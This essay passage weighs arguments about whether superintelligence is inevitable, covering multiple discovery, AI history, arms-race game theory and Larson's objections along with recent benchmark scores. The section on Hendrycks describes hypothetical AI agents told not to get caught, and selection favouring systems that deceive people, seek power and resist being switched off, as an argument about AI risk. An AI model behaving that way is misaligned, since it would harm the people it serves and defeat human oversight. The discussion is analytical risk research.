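Even without forgetting, a missed idea can take a long time to turn up. Clancy calculates that if it has a 2–3% chance of turning up each year, there is a 54–67% chance that it is still missing after twenty years. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions to the biologists' database as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of turning up each year, there is only a 12% chance that it is still missing after twenty years. Clancy thinks the ideas at risk of staying missing are those that turn out to be important but don't look it beforehand.

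The Cold War was a rough test, because it separated Soviet and Western researchers for decades. Their mathematics diverged considerably. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, despite asking everyone in the United States who might be able to help, until a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy finds no clear sign that renewed contact transformed mathematics as a whole. The two sides may have found the most important results separately, or heard about them despite the division.

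Barnett and colleagues say that invention "follows quickly" once the prerequisites exist, but there are clear exceptions. In another post on (Roughly) Daily, Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg, who found that all the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity in 1865, but biologists ignored his work for 35 years, until three of them reached the same results within a short time.

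Defenders can reply that something was missing in these cases. Kelly says a discovery needs the right beliefs, expectations, vocabulary, funds and appreciation as well as the right tools. He may be right, but with a list that long the thesis is true almost by definition, because any delay can be attributed to a missing prerequisite. If "prerequisites" means only the necessary materials and scientific knowledge, the thesis can be tested, and it is sometimes wrong by decades. Drago calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could answer him by saying how many years they mean by "quickly".

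### Societies that developed separately

Societies that had no contact with one another are a better test than scientists who read the same journals. Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who invaded Mexico in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation. Both societies had irrigated farms, cities with rectangular street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. But similarities between two large societies are easy to pick after the fact, and Spain also had oceangoing ships, steel and guns, which the Aztecs lacked.

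Kelly tried to measure the convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng had listed 53 prehistoric inventions that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in the three regions and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the Americas, where people had made 22 of the 53 inventions, lowered the correlation to 0.85.

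These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Troeng's list contains only inventions that appeared in at least three regions, so it can't show how many appeared in just one. Parts of the order could hardly have been different, since nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. And the first Americans brought fire, stone tools and sewn clothing from Asia rather than inventing them independently. Farming is better evidence because people seem to have invented it about six times, in different parts of the world and with different crops. In the Americas, they did so long after the land route from Asia had closed.

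Drago's main counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Mesoamerican craftsmen made small wheeled figures, usually described as toys, but there is no sign that anyone in the region used wheels for transport or pottery. The Maya built raised, paved roads, including one about a hundred kilometres long, so a lack of roads doesn't explain the lack of carts. Historians often point to the absence of animals that could pull a cart. Drago answers that the Incas had llamas and that people could have pushed carts or barrows. The llamas are weak support for his argument, because they lived thousands of kilometres away in steep mountains. Barrows are a better objection, but Europeans also used carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in Europe in the Middle Ages.

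The case supports Mechanize's claim about discovery, since Mesoamericans evidently did think of the wheel, but it counts against the further claim that societies must adopt whatever works best. The Spanish eventually brought wheeled transport to Mexico. As Drago points out, the spread of a useful technology is different from its independent invention, and only independent invention is evidence that the tech tree has a fixed shape.

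### Broad kinds and particular forms

Kelly thinks that the general idea of an invention is inevitable once the supporting technologies exist, but that its particular form depends on personalities, money, local materials and luck. Historians have counted 23 people who invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. They used different filaments, wires and voltages, so in Kelly's view the electric light bulb was bound to appear, but an oval bulb with a coil of tungsten inside was not. He admits that nobody could prove this without rerunning history.

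The form an invention takes can matter a great deal. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently worked out a formula needed to design a nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Spencer Weart found that they wrote it differently and disagreed about its importance. Four teams treated it as mere theory. Two used it in experiments, and one of those went on to build the bomb. So even if the formula was inevitable, it was not inevitable that the United States would be the country with nuclear weapons in 1945.

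Clancy reaches a similar view from his own figures, comparing knowledge to a tree whose main trunk is robust and whose branches and twigs are not. Whether superintelligence belongs to the trunk then depends largely on how broadly one describes it. Machines that do some kinds of intellectual work, from mechanical calculators to language models, look like part of the trunk, since people have built them by many different methods. A single system that outperforms people in nearly every field is a more specific invention, and an autonomous agent with that ability is more specific still. Barnett and colleagues think such agents are inevitable too, but on economic grounds. They argue that a machine that needs no human help can always do more work than one that does. Kelly also argues for technological inevitability, but he doubts that any single AI will outperform us at everything.

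### AI's own history

Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early one in 1958, but interest collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of such networks in 1969. Between 1970 and 1986 several people independently worked out backpropagation, the method developers still use to train networks with many layers. Backpropagation is a good example of multiple discovery, but the majority of AI researchers preferred other approaches for most of the next 25 years, while a small group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks.

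In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest and got 15% of the answers wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. Most of the field soon switched to their approach. They had trained the network on two graphics cards made for video games. Drawing a game on a screen requires doing a huge number of simple calculations at once, and training a neural network happens to require much the same.

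The idea of a fixed tech tree explains this well. The networks needed more computing power than researchers could afford in 1990, and they succeeded soon after it became cheap. A Swiss group had already won smaller contests in 2011 with similar networks on graphics chips, so without Hinton's team the breakthrough would probably have come a year or two later. The idea explains the chips less well. They were cheap because millions of people wanted to play games, and hardly anyone bought them for AI. Without that market, somebody would have had to pay for such chips to pursue a method that most experts had given up on. Somebody might still have paid for them for scientific computing, but perhaps much later.

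Drago emphasises more recent decisions. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later. OpenAI had started as a non-profit, and its donors pledged a billion dollars without expecting a return. It later released ChatGPT, which Drago says most of its staff did not expect to succeed. He concludes that such choices brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) decades closer, and cites experts' forecasts of the time left until AGI, which he says have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

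Those forecasts show that experts were surprised, but not what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret. Researchers in Montreal had already published attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in 2014. All eight of the transformer's inventors eventually left Google, and they could have taken the idea with them. Secrecy therefore seems more likely to have caused a delay of a few years than one of decades.

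Barnett and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But any invention looks prompt if the delay is measured from when its last prerequisite arrived. GPT-4's other prerequisites were in place by 2020 because gamers had paid for the early chips, a few researchers had persisted with neural networks, and Google had published the transformer design.

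Past accidents are also a poor guide to how easily AI research could be thrown off course now. In 1995 few people expected much from neural networks, which made them the kind of idea Clancy considers fragile. Today several large companies and governments are trying to make AI more capable, so one researcher's refusal would probably change little. But having many inventors protects a technology only against losing some of them. Héroult would still have made aluminium cheap if Hall had died young, but both would have failed without electric generators. AI developers share many such dependencies, including advanced chips that only a few factories can make.

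## Rivalry that leaves nobody free to stop

If only a few factories can make advanced chips, governments could in principle stop AI development by controlling those factories. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable therefore has to explain why governments won't. The usual explanation is rivalry. On this view, companies and countries can choose whether to build AI, but any that stopped would lose to one that carried on, so in practice they all carry on.

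### From Vinge to Amodei

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, allowed that thinking machines might prove impossible, but wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He wrote that laws or customs against such advances merely ensure "that someone else will get them first."

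Vinge's argument requires a rival who would continue if others stopped. If every government banned the work and enforced the ban, only secret projects would be left, and Vinge doesn't explain how they would succeed. It's also unclear what the winner would gain. Vinge thought that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined, and that any rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs. He considered human extinction a possible result. Extinction would kill the winner too, so competitors who keep racing must either doubt the danger or expect to escape it. Vinge still thought people were free to choose the starting conditions, and he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off.

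In January 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic is one of the competitors, gave a more detailed version. His essay is about "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Stopping this technology or even substantially slowing it, writes Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is "fundamentally untenable". The recipe is simple, so if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He doesn't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He calls this "the trap". (He adds that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people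 had invented the transistor, or even learned to control fire, but that is an argument about the order of invention, not about rivalry.)

Law is a familiar remedy for rivalry between companies, and Amodei thinks regulation and industry standards could manage the race within the democracies. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including loss of control, and said more aggressive rules might be needed later. By September he was asking companies and countries to coordinate the pace of progress. His case against stopping therefore rests mainly on rivalry with authoritarian states, above all China.

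His plan makes the outcome look less fixed than "untenable" suggests. He would deny those states chips and chip-making equipment, which he thinks could hold them back for a few years at most, until they learned to make their own. The democracies could use this lead to develop AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. If the democracies can hold their rivals back that long, they have considerable control over when powerful AI arrives. They could also offer chips in return for restraint that they can check.

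The business news site Quartz said that Amodei is helping to lead the gold rush he describes. That doesn't make him wrong, and he has asked for rules that would bind his own company too. But in the same essay he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and the belief that rivals will never stop can also be self-fulfilling.

### How competition can look like fate

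In 2015, Allan Dafoe described the mechanism that Genewein and colleagues cite, in which competition rewards societies that adopt a powerful technology and punishes those that refuse it. People everywhere argue about the technology and some turn it down, but competition determines whose choices last. Technology can therefore seem to develop by its own logic. A historian looking back several centuries later finds that nearly everyone adopted the technology and may conclude that it was bound to spread.

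Dafoe set limits on when this account applies, most prominently the scale of analysis. Historians who study one invention closely usually find people making choices that could have gone another way, while those who study whole civilisations over centuries are more likely to find a regular path. Dafoe thought both could be right, each at their own scale.

This matters for superintelligence because the forecasts are about a few companies and countries over a decade or two. A process that weeds out refusers over centuries is weak evidence of what Washington and Beijing will do by 2035. The pressure also varies over time, and some research in international relations links it to the changing distribution of power among states. And restraint is a competitive disadvantage only if somebody stays outside the agreement. A kingdom that gives up cannons may lose to a neighbour that keeps them, but that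 danger disappears if every kingdom gives them up.

Selection also depends on the advantage a technology gives now, whatever its later effects. If a technology made its owners rich for twenty years and then killed everyone, competition would favour it for twenty years. A superintelligence might be disastrous for whoever builds it, which is a problem for Vinge's argument but much less of one for Dafoe's, because his mechanism doesn't require anyone to be right about the future.

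### Selection among AI systems and their makers

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the idea of selection to AI systems themselves. The biologist Richard Lewontin had identified three conditions for natural selection, and none of them requires genes:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

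Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies will adapt them to different jobs. Developers will make new systems by copying, adjusting or learning from old ones. Users will prefer the systems that serve them best, and other developers will imitate those. AI systems could also evolve quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and a new generation of software can take minutes.

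Hendrycks expects the less constrained AI systems to spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also profit from the occasional crime that nobody would notice. It will tend to do slightly better, so more companies will want one like it. Hendrycks thinks similar pressures favour systems that deceive people, gain power and are hard to switch off.

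He calls such systems "selfish", but he means only that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. A spreadsheet that puts a clerk out of work would almost meet such a broad definition, so the word makes some of these systems sound more sinister than they are.

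Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to neural networks, which perform better but which nobody fully understands, and Hendrycks blames competition for this loss of control. Competition probably sped up the change, but a single developer with no rivals might well have made it too, because nobody knew how to write a program like ChatGPT using explicit rules.

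Hendrycks also describes the history of web browsers as a kind of evolution, but this example helps his argument less. He says that people abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer partly because it was vulnerable to security threats, so selection favoured safety there because users knew about the problem. Hendrycks could reply that he is more worried about harms users don't know about, since a system can spread by merely appearing useful. That seems right, and it means that whether selection favours safety depends on what users and regulators can detect.

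Hendrycks doesn't think any of this is inevitable. He writes that global coordination could prevent the competition, although it would be unprecedented. He finds it alarming that some influential technologists consider a takeover by AI natural or desirable. He also assumes that people will keep making AI more capable, and asks which systems will then spread. Whether they do depends on the developers, but the same reasoning applies to them.

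Suppose that firms racing to build superintelligence hold 10% of a market and grow by 50% a year, while cautious firms hold the other 90% and grow by 20%. After t years, the ratio of racing to cautious business is

(10/90) × (1.5/1.2)ᵗ = 1.25ᵗ / 9

The two groups have equal market shares after about ten years, and after twenty the racing firms hold 91% of the market. This happens without any firm changing its policy or anyone deciding that the industry should race. The cautious firms grow too, and after ten years they are six times as large as they were at the start.

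A rule that made both groups grow at the same rate would end the shift immediately. If it took effect in year five, the racing firms' share would stay at 25%. Even a partial rule would greatly slow the shift. If taxes or safety requirements cut the racing firms' growth to 25% a year from the start, they would need 54 years to catch up with the other group.

A simple case of the Price equation, the general formula for evolutionary change that Hendrycks relies on, shows where else the process could stop. If the racing firms' share is s, it changes over the next year by

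Δs = s(1 − s) × (1.5 − 1.2) / average growth factor

In the first year this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.23, or 2.2 percentage points. The change would be zero if all firms followed the same policy, because s(1 − s) would be zero, or if they all grew equally fast. The formula also assumes retention, meaning that racing firms keep racing. If 18% of their business switched to the cautious policy during that year, their share would not rise. Unlike beetles, which can't choose to become a different kind, firms can change policy in an afternoon if their boards decide to. Cautious firms that see their share falling might also start to race, and the racing group would then take over in much less than ten years.

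### When holding back is the better choice

Boards and governments also act on what they expect their rivals to do. Game theorists usually describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Suppose that your payoffs are as follows, and that your rival's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival races |
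|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better for you in both columns. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 1, although you would each get 3 if you both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it. Vinge and Amodei describe this situation.

If the 4 becomes a 2, racing alone is worth less than shared restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Your best choice is now to do whatever your rival does, so either shared restraint or a race is stable once both sides expect it. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if you think your rival is more likely than not to hold back.

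The risk of disaster can turn the first game into the second. Go back to the 4, but let it be the payoff of a race that succeeds, and let there be a chance p that racing ends in a disaster worth −10 to everyone. If your rival holds back, racing is now worth

4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

on average. This is less than the 3 you get from holding back if p is more than 1/14, or about 7%. Above that level, a government that cares only about its own interests has no reason to race against a rival that is holding back.

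It might still race because it expects its rival to. Suppose that the chance of disaster is the same whether one side races or both do. If your rival is racing anyway, you face that danger whatever you do, so you may as well compete for the prize. You should hold back only if the probability that your rival will hold back is above (1 − p)/(13p):

| Chance of disaster | How likely it must be that your rival holds back |
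|---|---|
| 5% | no probability is high enough |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 8% |

The more dangerous both sides think the race is, the less they need to trust each other to hold back. The case for restraint is stronger if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose each racer has an independent chance p of causing the disaster. If p is above 1/11, or about 9%, holding back is better even if your rival races.

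These payoffs are invented, and the threshold of 1 in 14 changes with them. If a successful race were worth 20 instead of 4, racing alone would be a bad idea only if you put the chance of disaster above 57%. If success were still worth 4 but the disaster were human extinction, valued at −1,000, a chance of 0.1% would be enough.

Much also depends on what happens to the side that holds back alone. That side gets 0 in the table, but Amodei fears that authoritarian states would subjugate the democracies. If you regard that as no better than the disaster itself and give it −10, then at a 20% risk you need to be 83% sure your rival will hold back, instead of 31%. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges this fear. It argues that being authoritarian is an internal feature of a country, and that the right question is whether the country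 is aggressive towards others. This is a fair distinction, although a government can't be sure how a peaceful rival would behave once it had overwhelming power. Amodei wants his chip policy to keep the democracies far enough ahead to "comfortably beat the autocracies", but a country that hears this has less reason to expect the democracies to hold back.

### When the sides disagree about the risk

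So far we have assumed that both countries agree on how dangerous the race is, but in reality they may not. Suppose a worried country puts the chance of disaster at 20% and a confident one puts it at 2%. The confident country values racing alone at 3.72, which is more than the 3 it expects if both hold back, so it races. The worried country foresees this. It expects −2 if it holds back and −1.2 if it races, so the confident country's choice leads it to race too, even though it believes both are making a terrible mistake.

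More competitors make this worse. If each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. Better evidence could bring their estimates together, but it might arrive late. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about Amodei's essay, asks how Amodei could ever find evidence that would make China stop. The comment cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the early systems are mostly safe and the later ones are not. In a case like that, nobody could observe the danger until somebody had built a dangerous system.

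But the two countries don't need to agree about the risk to make a deal. Even the confident country gets only 0.78 when both race, and would much rather have the 3 from shared restraint. It would most like to cheat. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching it in time, and the worried country then starts racing too, as it would have good reason to do. Cheating gives the confident country 3.72 if it gets away with it and 0.78 if it doesn't. Once the chance of getting caught is above about one in four, restraint is the better choice, even for a country that thinks the danger is small.

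Detecting cheating in time is the difficult part. If a lead of a few months were decisive, or a small group could build superintelligence in secret on ordinary computers, inspectors would arrive too late, and Vinge would be right that a ban only affects who gets there first. If building it takes enormous data centres and several years, cheating is much harder to hide. In that case, the lack of a meaningful enforcement mechanism, which Amodei complains about, would be a reason to create one.

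## The objection from unsolved scientific problems

Rivalry can keep countries working on superintelligence, but they could still fail, however much they spend, if success requires a scientific discovery that nobody has made. Erik Larson, a computer scientist who once helped to build databases of common sense for the US Department of Defense, based his case against inevitability on this possibility in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Larson, 2021). He calls the future of human-level AI "a scientific unknown" and doesn't claim that it is impossible. The myth in his title is that human-level AI is bound to arrive and that we are already on the way to it.

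### Waiting for a discovery

Larson uses the term "evolutionary technologists" for people such as Kelly and Kurzweil, who describe AI as something that evolves. He complains that, on this view, scientists don't have to discover anything, because if technology evolves by itself, nobody in particular needs to have the idea that makes it work.

Larson contrasts this with the atomic bomb. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the possibility, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Larson takes this as a warning not to bet against science, but he points out that Szilard worked from testable theories. He thinks nobody can test the claim that minds will evolve out of technology, because believers can always name a later year when their predicted one passes. That criticism is fair to open-ended predictions but less fair to Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI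 by 2029, which will soon turn out to be right or wrong.

Larson has a similar objection to the intelligence explosion. Humans already have human-level intelligence, and we don't know how to design anything more intelligent than ourselves. He imagines asking Bob, an ordinary man, to design a slightly cleverer Bob. Bob can't do it, so a machine exactly as intelligent as Bob couldn't either. The reply that thousands of fast copies of a brilliant researcher would get further than one Bob assumes that more work of the same sort would find the missing idea.

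Larson also argues that believing success is inevitable makes the discovery less likely. In *The End of Science?*, the book's closing chapter, he draws on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who worried in the 1950s that large, well-funded projects were crowding out individual thinkers. A new idea looks like a bad investment until its value becomes clear. Larson thinks companies therefore prefer to keep profiting from existing methods, and that talk of inevitable progress makes this look like a route to general intelligence.

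This point has some merit, since most of the money in AI since 2021 has gone into bigger and better-trained versions of one kind of system. But the boom has also funded researchers who favor other approaches. Yann LeCun, who kept working on neural networks when they were unfashionable, says language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in 2025 and founded a company to try another approach. Investors who are sure that AI is coming have a reason to back several routes to it.

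### Three ways to explain a wet street

The discovery Larson thinks is missing concerns a kind of reasoning that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. A wet street is enough to show how it differs from the two better-known kinds:

- **Deduction** applies a rule. Rain makes the street wet, and it is raining, so the street is wet. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be.
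- **Induction** draws a rule from repeated cases. The street has been wet every time it rained, so rain makes the street wet.
- **Abduction** guesses an explanation. The street is wet, so it has probably rained.

The last inference is invalid as a deduction, because a burst fire hydrant would also make the street wet. Peirce accepted that such guesses can be wrong. In his account, somebody notices a surprising fact, sees that a certain explanation would make it unsurprising, and so has a reason to suspect that the explanation is true.

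Larson argues that people do this all day without noticing. Most readers of "Raymond saw a puppy in the window. He wanted it." assume that Raymond wanted the puppy. They may change their minds if they learn that he had broken a window at home and was out shopping for a new one. Larson thinks scientists do the same on a larger scale. Copernicus's first model with the Sun at the centre of the solar system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old model did, so he can't simply have derived it from the data.

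His argument against inevitability then runs as follows:

1. General intelligence requires abduction.
2. Older AI programs relied on deduction, and machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither can be converted into abduction.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction itself.
5. So current research is not on a path to general intelligence.

A review for the Independent Institute reduces this argument to its first and fourth steps, and concludes from them that computers don't have human-level intelligence. This conclusion is only about the present, and leaves open whether or when someone will learn to program abduction.

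Much past experience supports the fourth step. On the projects Larson worked on, experts typed in facts such as "sprinklers shoot out water" and "living people have heads", and the work never ended. Just to explain why a street is wet, a program would need to know about hydrants, water pistols and firefighting aircraft, and also to work out which of its facts mattered in a given case.

Comparing explanations is easy once a computer has a list of them. Suppose that it rains one day in five, that a hydrant bursts one day in a thousand, and that either always soaks the street. When the street is wet, rain is 200 times as likely as a burst hydrant. If the sky has been clear all day, the hydrant is the more likely explanation. Thinking of the hydrant in the first place, and realising that the sky is relevant, is the hard part. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers tried to get programs to pick explanations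 out of a stock of logical rules, and they largely gave up.

The third step is the weak one. Deduction, induction and abduction are different forms of argument, but that doesn't show that a system trained by induction can't learn to do abduction. Training adjusts a network until it predicts well, and the network may learn any procedure that helps it predict. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story that stops just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the next word reliably, a system would need to work out who did it. Only experiments can show whether real systems learn to do this.

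*Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book in The New Atlantis, argues that Larson concedes too much by treating intelligence as a matter of logic, when it also involves judging what matters. The reviewer's coffee mug has countless properties, but when a gust of wind comes through the window, the only one that matters is that it can hold down his papers. If he is right, abduction is only part of what machines lack. But we can also test whether a machine notices that a mug can serve as a paperweight, so the same evidence bears on this objection and on Larson's.

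### The monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had warned since the 1960s that an early success need not be a first step towards the goal. He liked his brother Stuart's comparison to the first monkey to climb a tree, which could have claimed to be making progress towards the Moon. By the late 1950s, programs could prove theorems and solve logic puzzles. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of them, predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

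Dreyfus was right about those programs, whose methods worked on small, tidy problems but failed on everyday language and ordinary rooms. The American government spent about twenty million dollars on machine translation, then withdrew after the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a translator needs unlimited knowledge of the world. But Dreyfus was too confident about particular limits. In 1967 he lost to a chess program, after having mocked how weakly such programs played.

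Researchers at IBM eventually got usable translations from machines by comparing huge numbers of texts with their human translations, and neural networks later improved on the results. The first attempt had failed, but a different method worked. Larson concludes instead that translation must have been a much simpler problem than everyone had supposed. One can say that about any problem after a machine has solved it. A sceptic who always says so can never be proved wrong, which is Larson's own objection to the evolutionary technologists.

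Dreyfus's warning is more useful as a question about whether a method keeps working as the problems get harder. A monkey climbing toward the moon soon reaches the top of the tree. Rule-based programs likewise stopped improving on language within a few years, whereas neural networks have kept improving for more than a decade. That doesn't prove they will reach superintelligence, but it makes the comparison with the monkey less apt than it was in 1965.

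### An attempted proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is "intractable", meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. This is close to saying that learning from data could never produce a human-like mind. If that were true, further progress in machine learning would not support the argument that superintelligence is inevitable.

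They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source that pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that responds appropriately to a new situation s slightly more often than a random choice would:

Pr[A(s) is appropriate] ≥ chance + ε

The margin ε can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complicated. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so it would be striking if nobody could meet it.

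The proof links Ingenia's task to a puzzle already known to be hard. You get a source of questions with yes-or-no answers, and you are promised that either some short program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to decide which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that no efficient method can do this for every source, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

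Suppose Ingenia had an efficient method of learning. You could run it on the puzzle's source and test the resulting program on fresh questions. If the program beat chance, a perfect short program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, no such program would exist. Her method would then solve a puzzle that no efficient method can solve, so she can't have such a method.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts the result about arbitrary sources but denies that it applies to human behaviour. The argument works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any source that a computer can efficiently sample. She needs to learn only from human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, a person playing chess nearly always makes a legal move. Other sources, such as one whose answers come from a good cryptographic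 code, could be impossible to learn, but nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them.

He also shows that the proof would establish too much. Every step still holds if "labels for photographs" replaces "human behaviour", so the proof would also imply that learning to label photographs, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones, is intractable for machines, which already do both. Practical systems succeed because their designs suit the structure of the data, and a proof about learning in general does not account for this advantage.

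The proof isn't easily repaired by pointing to calculations that people can carry out but a machine could never learn from examples. A person with a secret key can encrypt a message so that no machine without the key can predict the result, but other people without the key can't predict it either, so predicting it isn't part of human-like intelligence. And when people work through a long calculation, they usually write down the steps, which a machine could learn from.

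Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but he says he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be too hard to learn for some other reason, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof AGI is inevitable.

### Success without a theory

Larson writes that to build a smarter brain we must first understand how our own brains think. The best answer is that intelligence can be produced without a theory of it, since natural selection built our brains by trial and error. As discussed in an earlier section, this shows that intelligence is possible, but not that it is easy to engineer.

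Engineers have since done something similar. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, solely to predict the next piece of text. It could also translate, do simple arithmetic and pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had programmed it to do any of these. Later models can do far more, and researchers still can't fully explain how.

Larson could reply that nobody knew beforehand how much prediction could achieve, and that many experts, like him, expected progress to stop early. He could add that the models learned from text written by people who already had the intelligence in question. Both points are right, and they support his view that success was never certain, but not his advice that researchers should admit that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, is "a dead end".

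### Larson's tests, five years later

Larson named several things that machines couldn't do. The example that has most clearly failed to hold up is the Winograd schema, a short question about what a pronoun refers to. One says that a trophy wouldn't go into a suitcase "because it was so small", and asks which of the two was small. People get at least 95% right, and guessing gets 50%. Larson wrote in 2021 that the best systems got about 60% right, and called this "disguised idiocy".

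His figure was already out of date. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, and that another scored 90.1% in 2019. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, confirms that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. Its co-authors include the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning whom Larson often cites. These scores did not settle whether the systems had common sense, though. The 2023 paper argues that the schemas, like the Turing test, have weaknesses that a system can exploit without human-level intelligence.

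Larson was also wrong about reading comprehension. He proposed a test in which a judge pastes a news article or story into a computer and asks questions about it. His example was a story about a man who tries to use an old employee discount at a shop in a new town, followed by thirteen questions, such as whether the man used to work in that shop or in another one owned by the same company. Larson wrote that no "existing or foreseeable" system could answer them. People now paste documents into chatbots and ask about them every day, and although the chatbots make mistakes, they rarely get questions like these wrong.

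A smaller example was "The box is in the pen", a sentence Bar-Hillel used in 1960. In October 2020 Google Translate rendered "pen" in French as a writing instrument instead of an enclosure. Writers on AI have repeated the sentence so often that newer systems have probably been trained on explanations of it, which makes a correct translation today weak evidence of understanding.

The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, is harder to score. Larson said in 2021 that no computer had ever passed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But the researchers had told it to play a character, and Larson had already objected to Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot that fooled a third of its judges by posing as a cheeky thirteen-year-old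 from Ukraine. Larson wanted longer conversations and a rule that contestants must answer directly. Rapaport (2026) notes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed and whether passing shows intelligence. He thinks it matters more whether we take them to be intelligent.

Driverless cars are a mixed case. Larson thought that unusual situations on the road were holding them back and that more data wouldn't be enough. By 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week without a driver, though only in parts of a few American cities, and staff could advise the cars remotely. Larson has been right about image recognition so far, since changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can still fool neural networks.

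### ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and the new proofs

Newer tests come closer to measuring abduction. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to guess the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none of them, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

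The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory.

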